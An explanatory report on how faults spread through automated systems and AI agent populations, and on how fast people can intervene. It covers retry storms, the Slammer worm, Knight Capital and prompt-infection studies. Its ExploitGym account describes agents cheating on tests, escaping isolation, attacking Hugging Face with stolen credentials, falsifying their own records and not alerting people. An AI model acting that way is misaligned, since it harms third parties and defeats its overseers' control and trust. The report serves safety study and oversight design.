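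Regulators had already begun to act. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), issued in May as its most serious kind of alert, listed seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings. Companies had to report what they had done, but the actions were voluntary. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the July event, required NERC to file a first set of mandatory standards by the end of the year.

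NERC's proposed rules would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM expects this first set to leave out ride-through, which should follow in 2027.

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) presents a version of PJM's proposed ride-through rules. Under that version, a data centre could use less power during a deep voltage dip but would have to return to more than 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A similar rule in Texas exempts many sites that were running or had signed connection agreements by mid-November 2025, so a lot of equipment may keep its old settings.

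Dominion, the utility in northern Virginia, requires new data centres to survive at least six attempts to switch a line back on, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds, which closely matches the sequence of July 2024. This requirement would not by itself have prevented the second wave of July 2026, because high voltage caused that wave.

### How a short fault becomes a long outage

The Virginia utility's equipment was retrying a failed operation when it kept switching the line back on, and the retries caused five of the six dips. Similarly, a computer program that gets no answer from a service usually sends its request again, which is sensible because most such failures are brief.

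Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Each customer's program waits one second for an answer and makes up to three attempts. Then a network fault cuts the service off for ten seconds. When the connection returns, new requests still arrive at 700 a second, along with retries of those that failed. The service can't keep up, and a queue forms.

Once more than 1,000 requests are waiting, each takes over a second to reach the front. By then the program that sent it has given up and sent another. The service works at full capacity on abandoned requests, and every new request is sent three times. It now receives 2,100 requests a second, more than twice what it can handle, even though the network fault ended long ago. This overload, called a retry storm, ends only if someone cuts the traffic or if new requests fall below about 333 a second, a third of the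 service's capacity.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this kind of outage in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and feedback keeps it there after the trigger is gone. They called a system vulnerable if it works normally but would not recover from a large enough disturbance. The service above is vulnerable at any load between 333 and 1,000 requests a second. Many companies deliberately run their systems in the vulnerable range because staying below it would leave most of their computers idle. Bronson and colleagues regarded the feedback, rather than the trigger, as the root cause because many different triggers can start the same loop.

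A follow-up study by Lexiang Huang and colleagues, *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them, and outages of four to ten hours were the most common.

Retries multiply when services are stacked. If a website, the service behind it and the database software behind that each try up to four times, one click can result in 64 requests to a struggling database.

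### Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services rents computing to a large share of the internet's businesses, and its outage in October 2025 interrupted services including Snapchat and British banks. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes three stages of the outage.

The trigger was a timing error. DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on, publishes its network addresses through automatic programs, and Amazon runs three copies of the program that installs new address lists. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly and installed an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which had just installed the newer list, then deleted the old list as part of its cleanup. This left DynamoDB with no address in that region, so nothing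 could reach it. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

The second stage was a metastable failure. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers keeps a record called a lease for each physical machine, which it must renew regularly using DynamoDB. Many leases lapsed during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Amazon described this as "congestive collapse". Customers still could not start new servers, although the original fault was over.

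Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the system, which emptied their queues. The leases were back by 5:28 a.m., just over three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

In the third stage, a safety check made the outage worse. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, regularly test each server and stop using any that fails. New servers were now starting before their network settings had reached them, so they alternated between failing and passing the test. The load balancers kept removing and restoring working capacity, and the extra testing slowed the checking system. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors subsided. New servers were starting normally by early afternoon, about fourteen hours after the first fault.

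Google had met a smaller version of the second stage in June 2025, when its restarting programs overloaded a database.

### Waiting longer after each failure

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt, often doubling the wait from one second to two, four, eight and so on up to a limit. If 10,000 programs lose contact with a service at the same moment and each retries every second, the service receives 10,000 requests a second for as long as the fault lasts. With doubling, each program retries only five times in the first minute instead of about sixty. But without jitter, a random variation in the waits, all 10,000 would still retry at the same five moments.

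Backoff works well when a fixed set of programs keeps retrying. It helps less when new customers keep arriving, because each new request starts with a short wait. In the retry storm example, longer waits would delay the second and third attempts, but if all attempts kept failing, the service would still eventually receive 2,100 attempts a second.

Limiting the total number of retries deals with this. Google's engineers recommend that a program stop retrying when retries exceed about 10% of its requests. The service in the example would then receive at most 770 requests a second, fewer than it can handle, and its queue would clear. The limit makes each program slightly worse on an ordinary day, because some customers see an error that one more attempt would have avoided, and this is one reason programmers leave it out.

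### Agents that repeat failed calls

There is little public evidence that AI agents have caused a retry storm. The clearest record of agents repeating failed calls on a large scale comes from the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code, which leaked in March 2026. When a conversation grows too long, the program has the model summarise it. If the summary failed, the program used to retry without limit. According to a programmer's note in the code, 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row, one of them 3,272 times, and the failures wasted about 250,000 calls a day. The program was changed to stop retrying after three failures.

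That is only about three wasted calls a second, far too few to overload Anthropic's servers. The loop was in the ordinary code around the model, so it is weak evidence about whether models themselves repeat failed actions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of several agents working together and found that about one in six of the failures they classified were needless repetitions of steps. But most of those steps had already succeeded, and repeating them wasted time without endangering a service.

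Waymo's cars came closer to this pattern during the San Francisco blackout, when their requests overwhelmed the remote staff. But the backlog was limited because stopped cars sent no new requests, whereas programs that retry send more the longer they wait.

### Why testing one unit is not enough

A tester who raised the frequency to 50.2 hertz and saw a German solar system switch off would have passed it, along with all the others. The Virginia data centres also did what their owners wanted, since the computers kept running. According to a commentary in the trade magazine POWER, when a data centre switches to backup power, the trouble this causes on the grid doesn't appear in its own records. NERC learned about the counting rule only by talking to the owners.

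To find the danger, a grid planner has to add up how much demand will disconnect at each voltage and after how many dips. That means collecting settings from companies that have no reason of their own to compare them. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asked planners to collect these settings and look for single faults that would cause too much demand to disconnect at once. An earlier NERC survey had found that grid companies generally lacked the procedures to do this.

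A computer service also needs more than a test at normal load. The service in the retry example would pass one at 700 requests a second, and even at 900. Engineers would have to interrupt the service under load, with realistic customers that retry, and see whether it recovered by itself. After the October outage, Amazon said it would add tests of the recovery process that had collapsed, limit incoming work according to queue length, and cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when its checks fail.

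## How errors and plans spread from agent to agent

The solar plants in California and the data centres in Virginia shut off together without sending each other messages. But AI agents often email each other, post in shared channels and read files that other agents wrote, so a mistake or a plan can spread to agents that were never exposed to its original cause.

### How fast contagion grows

Suppose a population has N agents, and I of them have already picked up a fault. At first nearly every agent they contact is unaffected, and each affected agent passes the fault on k times an hour. Later, more of their contacts already have it, and those contacts add nothing. The number of affected agents therefore grows at an hourly rate of

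k × I × (1 − I/N)

where 1 − I/N is the share of agents still unaffected. While that share is close to 1, the number doubles every 0.69/k hours. If k is 5, it doubles about every 8 minutes. One affected agent among 10,000 becomes about 150 after an hour, 6,900 after two hours and nearly all of them after three. Someone who checked after the first hour would find more than 98% of the agents working normally.

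The value of k depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose each affected agent sends ten messages an hour to randomly chosen agents, and a message misleads a vulnerable reader half the time. If every agent runs on the vulnerable model, k is 5 and the doubling time is 8 minutes. If only one in ten does, nine in ten messages go to agents that aren't vulnerable, so k is 0.5 and the doubling time is 83 minutes.

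How similar the agents are can also determine whether an outbreak happens. If someone corrects each misled agent after an hour on average, each one in the uniform population will mislead about five others first. In the mixed population, each will mislead half an agent on average, so the fault will soon die out.

The formula assumes that any agent can contact any other. Agents in small closed teams would spread a fault quickly within the team but seldom beyond it.

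### The Slammer worm

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

The formula explains most of this speed. Each infected computer sent the worm to an average of about 4,000 random internet addresses a second. Roughly 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so an infected computer found a new victim about every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infections should double about every 10 seconds, close to the doubling time Moore and colleagues measured. At the measured rate, the worm should have reached 90% of the vulnerable machines in under three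 minutes, but it took longer because its traffic clogged the networks.

Only about one address in 57,000 was vulnerable, yet the worm spread faster than anyone could respond because trying each address took almost no time. Variety slows contagion only in proportion to the number of wasted contacts, so a program that makes thousands of contacts a second can spread quickly even if most of them fail.

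The traffic Slammer generated put many of Bank of America's cash machines out of service and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper, though the worm did not delete or steal files. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, so the victims shared both the flaw and the failure to patch it.

### Messages that copy themselves

A computer worm needs a programming error that behaves the same way every time, whereas a message that misleads one copy of a language model may fail on the next. Early experiments tested whether such messages could spread anyway.

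In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million copies of LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads pictures and text. In each round the copies paired off at random. One partner picked a picture from its memory, the two chatted about it, and the other partner stored it. The researchers altered one picture so that copies would tend to pick it and would give harmful answers after seeing it, then placed it in the memory of a single copy. After about 30 rounds, nearly all the copies had stored it.

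Gu and colleagues also calculated that such an outbreak would die out if a copy's chance of recovering in each round were at least half the chance that an infected partner's picture infects it. The threshold is half because a copy receives a picture in only half of its chats.

Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari got a similar result with plain text in *Prompt Infection* (2024). Their message included an instruction for each agent that read it to pass it on, and the number of affected agents followed the same S-shaped curve as the formula above. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and both groups designed their messages to spread. The experiments show that contagion can spread between language models, but they provide little evidence about how often it would start by accident.

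In *Agents of Chaos*, a more recent study, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents interact with people and one another in a less controlled setting. The agents had their own email accounts, files and computers, and were connected to chat channels. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

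One researcher tried three times to trap two of the agents, Ash and Flux, in an endless exchange, and failed each time. On the third attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it, and the confusion lasted about six minutes.

On the fourth attempt, the researcher told each of two agents, Flux and Ash, to answer whatever the other posted and add a question. They kept this up for at least nine days and designed a procedure for coordinating agents in that time. Flux also set up a task on its server that would check for messages from Ash indefinitely.

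The exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a short novel, so it cost very little. But neither agent had a reason to stop, and the person who started it did not own either of them. During an earlier apparent loop, the owner had panicked and shut down Flux, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues also report unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. But in another case, agents coordinated in response to suspicious requests from a person, so contact between agents can spread caution too.

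### How a thousand agents came to agree

Contact with one another can make agents more alike even when nobody is trying to mislead them. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent started with one of the options at random. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen, and asked it to choose again. The instructions did not tell it to follow the majority.

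Nine of the ten models they tested followed nearly the same rule. If m is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B, the chance that the next agent chooses A is

½ × (1 + tanh(b × m))

where tanh is a standard function that rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The number b, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others, and differs from model to model.

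In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. If b is 0.5, the next agent joins the majority 55% of the time, and the lead tends to shrink. If b is 1, the figure is 60%, and the lead stays the same. If b is 3.75, about the value for GPT-4 Turbo, the figure is 82%, and the lead grows until everyone agrees. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet come to point the same way.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force, b, to stay unanimous because they contain more agents that might switch. In a unanimous group, the chance that an agent switches to the other option is about e^(−2b). At b = 3.75 this is about 1 in 1,800, so a group of 1,000 is often unanimous. At b = 2 it is about 1 in 55, and a group of 1,000 will nearly always have some dissenters. In most models b also weakens as the group grows.

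In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while agents on two weaker models never did. The researchers estimated the largest group that could agree at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for groups of 1,000 is thin. In the preprint, only one run with GPT-4 Turbo used that many agents, and the estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at that size is inferred from its majority force (how strongly an agent tends to follow the majority). More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, which suggests that current models would too, but the study only tested models from 2024 or earlier.

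The thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1 deciding whether to leave a fund could not see one another's decisions, and they split when both choices were defensible. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment also started out split, but seeing one another's choices led them to agree. Anyone who tested these agents one at a time would have seen each answer about half the time and predicted that a thousand of them would divide about evenly.

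De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that individually well-behaved agents could settle into a harmful shared state through conformity alone. He cautioned that the experiment does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. The choice had no right answer and no consequences, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. An agent with a reason to prefer one option might resist the majority. Still, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, cites stock market flash crashes as an example of the unwanted synchronisation that research on agreement among agents could help avert.

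A small group can also redirect a larger one. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues rewarded pairs of agents for picking the same name, and whole populations settled on one. When the researchers added agents that always used a different name, the rest switched to it once this minority was large enough.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

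In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, which asks each agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents ended up sharing a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got past the barriers between them, and some falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

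The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified weakness, and agents given such targets usually began looking for ways to cheat. Late on 8 July, one of these agents posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

That amounts to doubling every half hour, but only 23 more agents joined in the following three hours. The supply of agents looking for a way to cheat may have run out, since the numbers rose again when OpenAI launched new sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The growth formula fits this kind of spread poorly because a worm has to reach each victim separately, whereas an agent that found the board could read what all the earlier agents had left there.

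Within an hour of the first message, one agent posted a way to work out a task's answer without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so any of them could have got full marks by submitting the answer. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on ways to fool the check they expected. Their shared error came from the paper, and agents that arrived later could also pick it up from the board.

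Some practices arose separately in several copies and then spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Others followed, and METR found that one agent copied the idea seven minutes after a mailbox appeared. By 13 July the agents had posted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

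Corrections spread in the same way. One agent tried a risky experiment on its own system and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat it. Copies that couldn't communicate could have made the same fatal mistake one after another. When another agent wrongly predicted a wave of system restarts, others soon posted evidence against it.

A few coordinators also passed plans down to other agents. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. When METR traced 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received assignments that originated with that agent. Such an agent could spread one bad judgement to a large part of the group without persuading the others directly.

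### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found and posted working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent repeated the method and posted it for the others.

At that point about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share rose past 90% over the following hours. Joining peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. UTC, about four hours after the discovery. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

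Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works towards its next step, that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As more agents joined, later agents could use this kind of argument more often, so the attack could keep growing even among agents that recognised the problem.

METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of single agents' actions and reasoning, for signs that an agent had considered alerting a person. It found between three and six cases, and none of those agents followed through. Some of them reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no obvious way to reach anyone. Other agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. One of them, after seeing a private key (a secret credential) in some logs, posted a call for urgent containment,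 addressed to the same population of agents that was causing the problem.

A system that relies on agents to report one another would have failed here. If 700 agents each had a 1% chance of reporting and decided independently, the probability that none would report is less than one in a thousand. None did, which suggests that the chance was far below 1%, or that whatever kept one agent silent also kept the others silent.

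### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had transcripts selected by OpenAI, which covered less than a third of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI later supplied a set that METR considers nearly complete, though most transcripts lack small parts and some contain falsified entries. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

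Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, do most of the reading. These agents made errors that took a while to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had misled the investigators. The figure of 700 attackers and the search for agents that considered alerting people depend on the reading agents' classifications.

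The investigators could not run further tests on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. They disclosed that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting choices, though they stand by their findings. OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

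### Whether the agents' likeness was to blame

Some evidence suggests that the agents' similarity made it easier for them to act together. Agents often understood clipped messages that gave almost no context, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. They also had the same aims. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer, while 25 gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Most needed little persuading once someone had posted a working method.

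But identical weights alone did not produce this behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. Most of those had impossible tasks, and many had enough budget to run for days. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the proportion of copies that misbehave depends on the input, and it was unusually high for impossible tasks.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but this is not strong evidence of variety among the copies, because most of them may never have had the chance. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, so at most 53 stayed out. Some of the other non-participants had probably stopped running before the attack started.

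At least one agent refused to take part, reasoning that the attack was malicious and that it should keep away. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it social engineering (getting access by manipulating people), and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Copies of one model can therefore reach different judgements about the same events, and one copy's objection can change what another does. But the first agent's refusal did not stop the attack, which needed only some of the agents to continue.

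The agents may also have cooperated because of their training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in certain cases. This would also be a shared disposition, but a narrow one that a developer could change without making the copies less alike in other ways.

The incident included a second model, which allows a rough comparison. METR's final set of transcripts included 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The percentages are rounded, and the two groups may have had different budgets or run at different times, so the gap may not come from the models. Still, more than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents appear to have joined, and METR notes that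 agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

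## How much time is left to intervene

The intervention time of a failure is the period in which stopping it would still prevent most of the harm. The people in charge must detect the failure, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act early enough for the action to take effect within that period.

Suppose a company's agents start paying customers the wrong refunds. It takes 20 minutes for a complaint to reach the right team, 25 to trace the error to the agents, 20 to get a manager's permission to switch them off, 10 to do so and 3 for payments already under way to finish. The response takes 78 minutes, of which a better off switch would save at most 10. If software noticed the odd refunds within a minute, and staff had standing permission to switch the agents off first and look for the cause later, the response could take 14 minutes.

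### Which parts software can shorten

Detection is often the step that software can shorten the most. Hugging Face found the July 2026 intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

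Hugging Face also used AI agents to diagnose the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. A firm that plans to diagnose failures with a commercial model should check beforehand that its safety filters won't block the evidence.

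OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, had trouble deciding how to respond to warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. OpenAI reported that staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, which were using a software store as a message board, and that the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity knocked the store out of service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave one another messages. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings.

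OpenAI's monitors read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It now expects those staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building software to end a test when nobody answers. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it designed them knowing what this attack looked like.

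The final delay is the hardest to shorten with software, because a driverless car needs somewhere to pull over and a crashed computer can't download a fix.

### How harm grows during the delay

When a fixed number of copies misbehave at a steady rate,

harm = copies × harmful actions per minute × minutes

If 100,000 copies each take 2 harmful actions a minute, together they take 200,000 a minute. That adds up to 15.6 million in 78 minutes, or 1 million if someone stops them after 5. Saving a minute in diagnosis therefore prevents as many harmful actions as saving a minute in detection.

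When the fault spreads from agent to agent, the number affected at first doubles every d minutes:

affected agents = agents affected at the start × 2^(minutes / d)

If the number of affected agents doubles every 10 minutes (d = 10), it grows 64-fold in an hour and about 220-fold in 78 minutes. Stopping after 50 minutes instead of 60 halves the number of affected agents, whereas if harm accumulated at a steady rate, stopping then would cut it by only a sixth.

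The growth slows once many agents are affected, because fewer are left to mislead. Even so, a larger population gives people little extra time. With d at 10 and one affected agent at the start, half of a population of 10,000 is affected after about 133 minutes. For a population of a million, which is a hundred times as large, it takes about 199 minutes, or 66 minutes longer.

The sensitivity of the alarm matters more. An alarm that sounds when 1% of agents are affected leaves about 66 minutes until half of them are, and one that sounds at 10% leaves about 32. If d is 1 instead of 10, these times fall to under 7 minutes and just over 3.

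OpenAI's two 30-minute limits add up to an hour. A response within an hour would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which took days. But in the examples above, an hour is long enough for 12 million harmful actions, or for a spreading fault to grow 64-fold.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 its faulty software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered, and the company lost more than $460 million. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

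A program called SMARS received customers' orders and split each into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days, a technician installed it on seven of SMARS's eight servers but missed the other. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a check.

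Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received customers' orders with the reused setting and started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal to stop. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors traded at the wrong price.

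Knight's senior staff saw large holdings building up as the market opened, in an account that collected trades Knight couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and short sales together. At the average rate those positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

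The staff then had to diagnose the fault while the system was running. Their monitoring tool didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where each one came from. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and SMARS stayed connected while the technology team looked for the cause.

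One attempted repair made things worse, though it began with the usually sensible step of undoing the latest change. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code in its place, and more customer orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting all eight servers would have stopped the failure whatever the cause.

Knight already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some of its trading strategies when their losses passed a limit, but SMARS had none. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

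### Nine failures compared

The table gives the time from the first effect to each later stage. A dash marks a stage with no firm time.

| Event | First effect | Detection | Stop | Full recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 25 January | — | too late for over 90% of victims, infected within 10 minutes | — | Moore and colleagues |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 6 May, 2:32 p.m., large sale begins | 13 minutes, by software | 13 minutes | about 28 minutes for most prices | CFTC and SEC |
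| Knight Capital, 2012 | 1 August, 9:30 a.m. | around the opening, by staff | 45 minutes | none; loss above $460 million | SEC |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 19 July, 04:09 UTC | — | 78 minutes | about 10 days for 99% of sensors | CrowdStrike |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | 25 April | about 2 days | about 2 days, in part | about 4 days | OpenAI |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | 12 June, 10:45 a.m. | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Google Cloud |
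| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | 20 December, afternoon | — | 6 p.m., service paused | — | Waymo |
| Wuhan robotaxis, 2026 | 31 March, evening | 8:57 p.m., first reports to police | — | nearly 2 hours for some passengers | Caixin Global, Reuters |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | about 2 days by Hugging Face, 9 by OpenAI | about 2½ days | about 5 days for the affected machines | OpenAI, Hugging Face |

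The two slowest detections both involved language models. GPT-4o and the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running normally, so no crash raised an alarm. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It learned of its own part in the attack three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had used them.

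Recovering from a failure can take much longer than stopping it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in just over an hour, but people then spent days repairing computers by hand. Among the failures with a known stopping time, only the Flash Crash stopped in under half an hour, and a computer stopped it.

The table probably makes responses look slower than they usually are, because companies rarely have to publish reports on faults they catch within the first minute.

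### People watching fast machines

Some failures end before a person could notice them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) counted 18,520 sudden jumps and falls in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, or a dozen or more per trading day. In each, the price changed at least ten times in a row in one direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. One crash lasted 25 thousandths of a second. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 thousandths of a second to see that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about a second to notice a signal and physically respond to it.

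The sizes of moves lasting more than a second fitted a power law, as they do over longer periods, meaning that large moves became rarer at a steady rate. The fit broke down when the researchers included shorter moves. They concluded that people still influence prices over a second or more, but that only the programs do over shorter times.

Their explanation involves programs that act alike. In their model, each trader looks at the last m price changes and follows one of 2^(m+1) strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds has time for only a few price changes. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 1,000 traders would average more than 60 to a strategy. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell together, so price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. When there are more strategies than traders, quadrupling the number of traders only doubles the swings. The same difference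 holds between correlated and independent copies of an AI model.

Johnson and colleagues had no records of who made the trades, so they could not check whether programs had crowded into a few strategies. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events across several years and found that liquidity, the supply of orders waiting to trade, was the main factor. A market with few waiting orders can drop suddenly even if its traders all use different strategies. Whichever explanation is right, nobody can intervene during a crash that lasts 25 milliseconds.

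People can also miss slower failures, because they are bad at watching for rare faults. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Knight's staff had a similar problem, because they had got used to ignoring a certain kind of email.

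Even an attentive person needs time to take over. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car in non-emergency conditions, they took between 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about half a mile in 26 seconds.

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it. At most, the person can judge whether the overall results look acceptable. Operators who rarely take over also lose the skill they would need to do it well.

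In several countries, nuclear reactor designers have to assume that operators will do nothing for the first 30 minutes after an accident starts, so the automatic systems must keep the plant safe for that long. Knight's staff had 45 minutes in all, and no automatic system to give them time to think.

### Agents that take seconds or minutes over each step

Language model agents are much slower than trading programs because a model has to write out its reasoning and its next command before it acts. Each step can take seconds or minutes, so people might seem to have plenty of time to respond.

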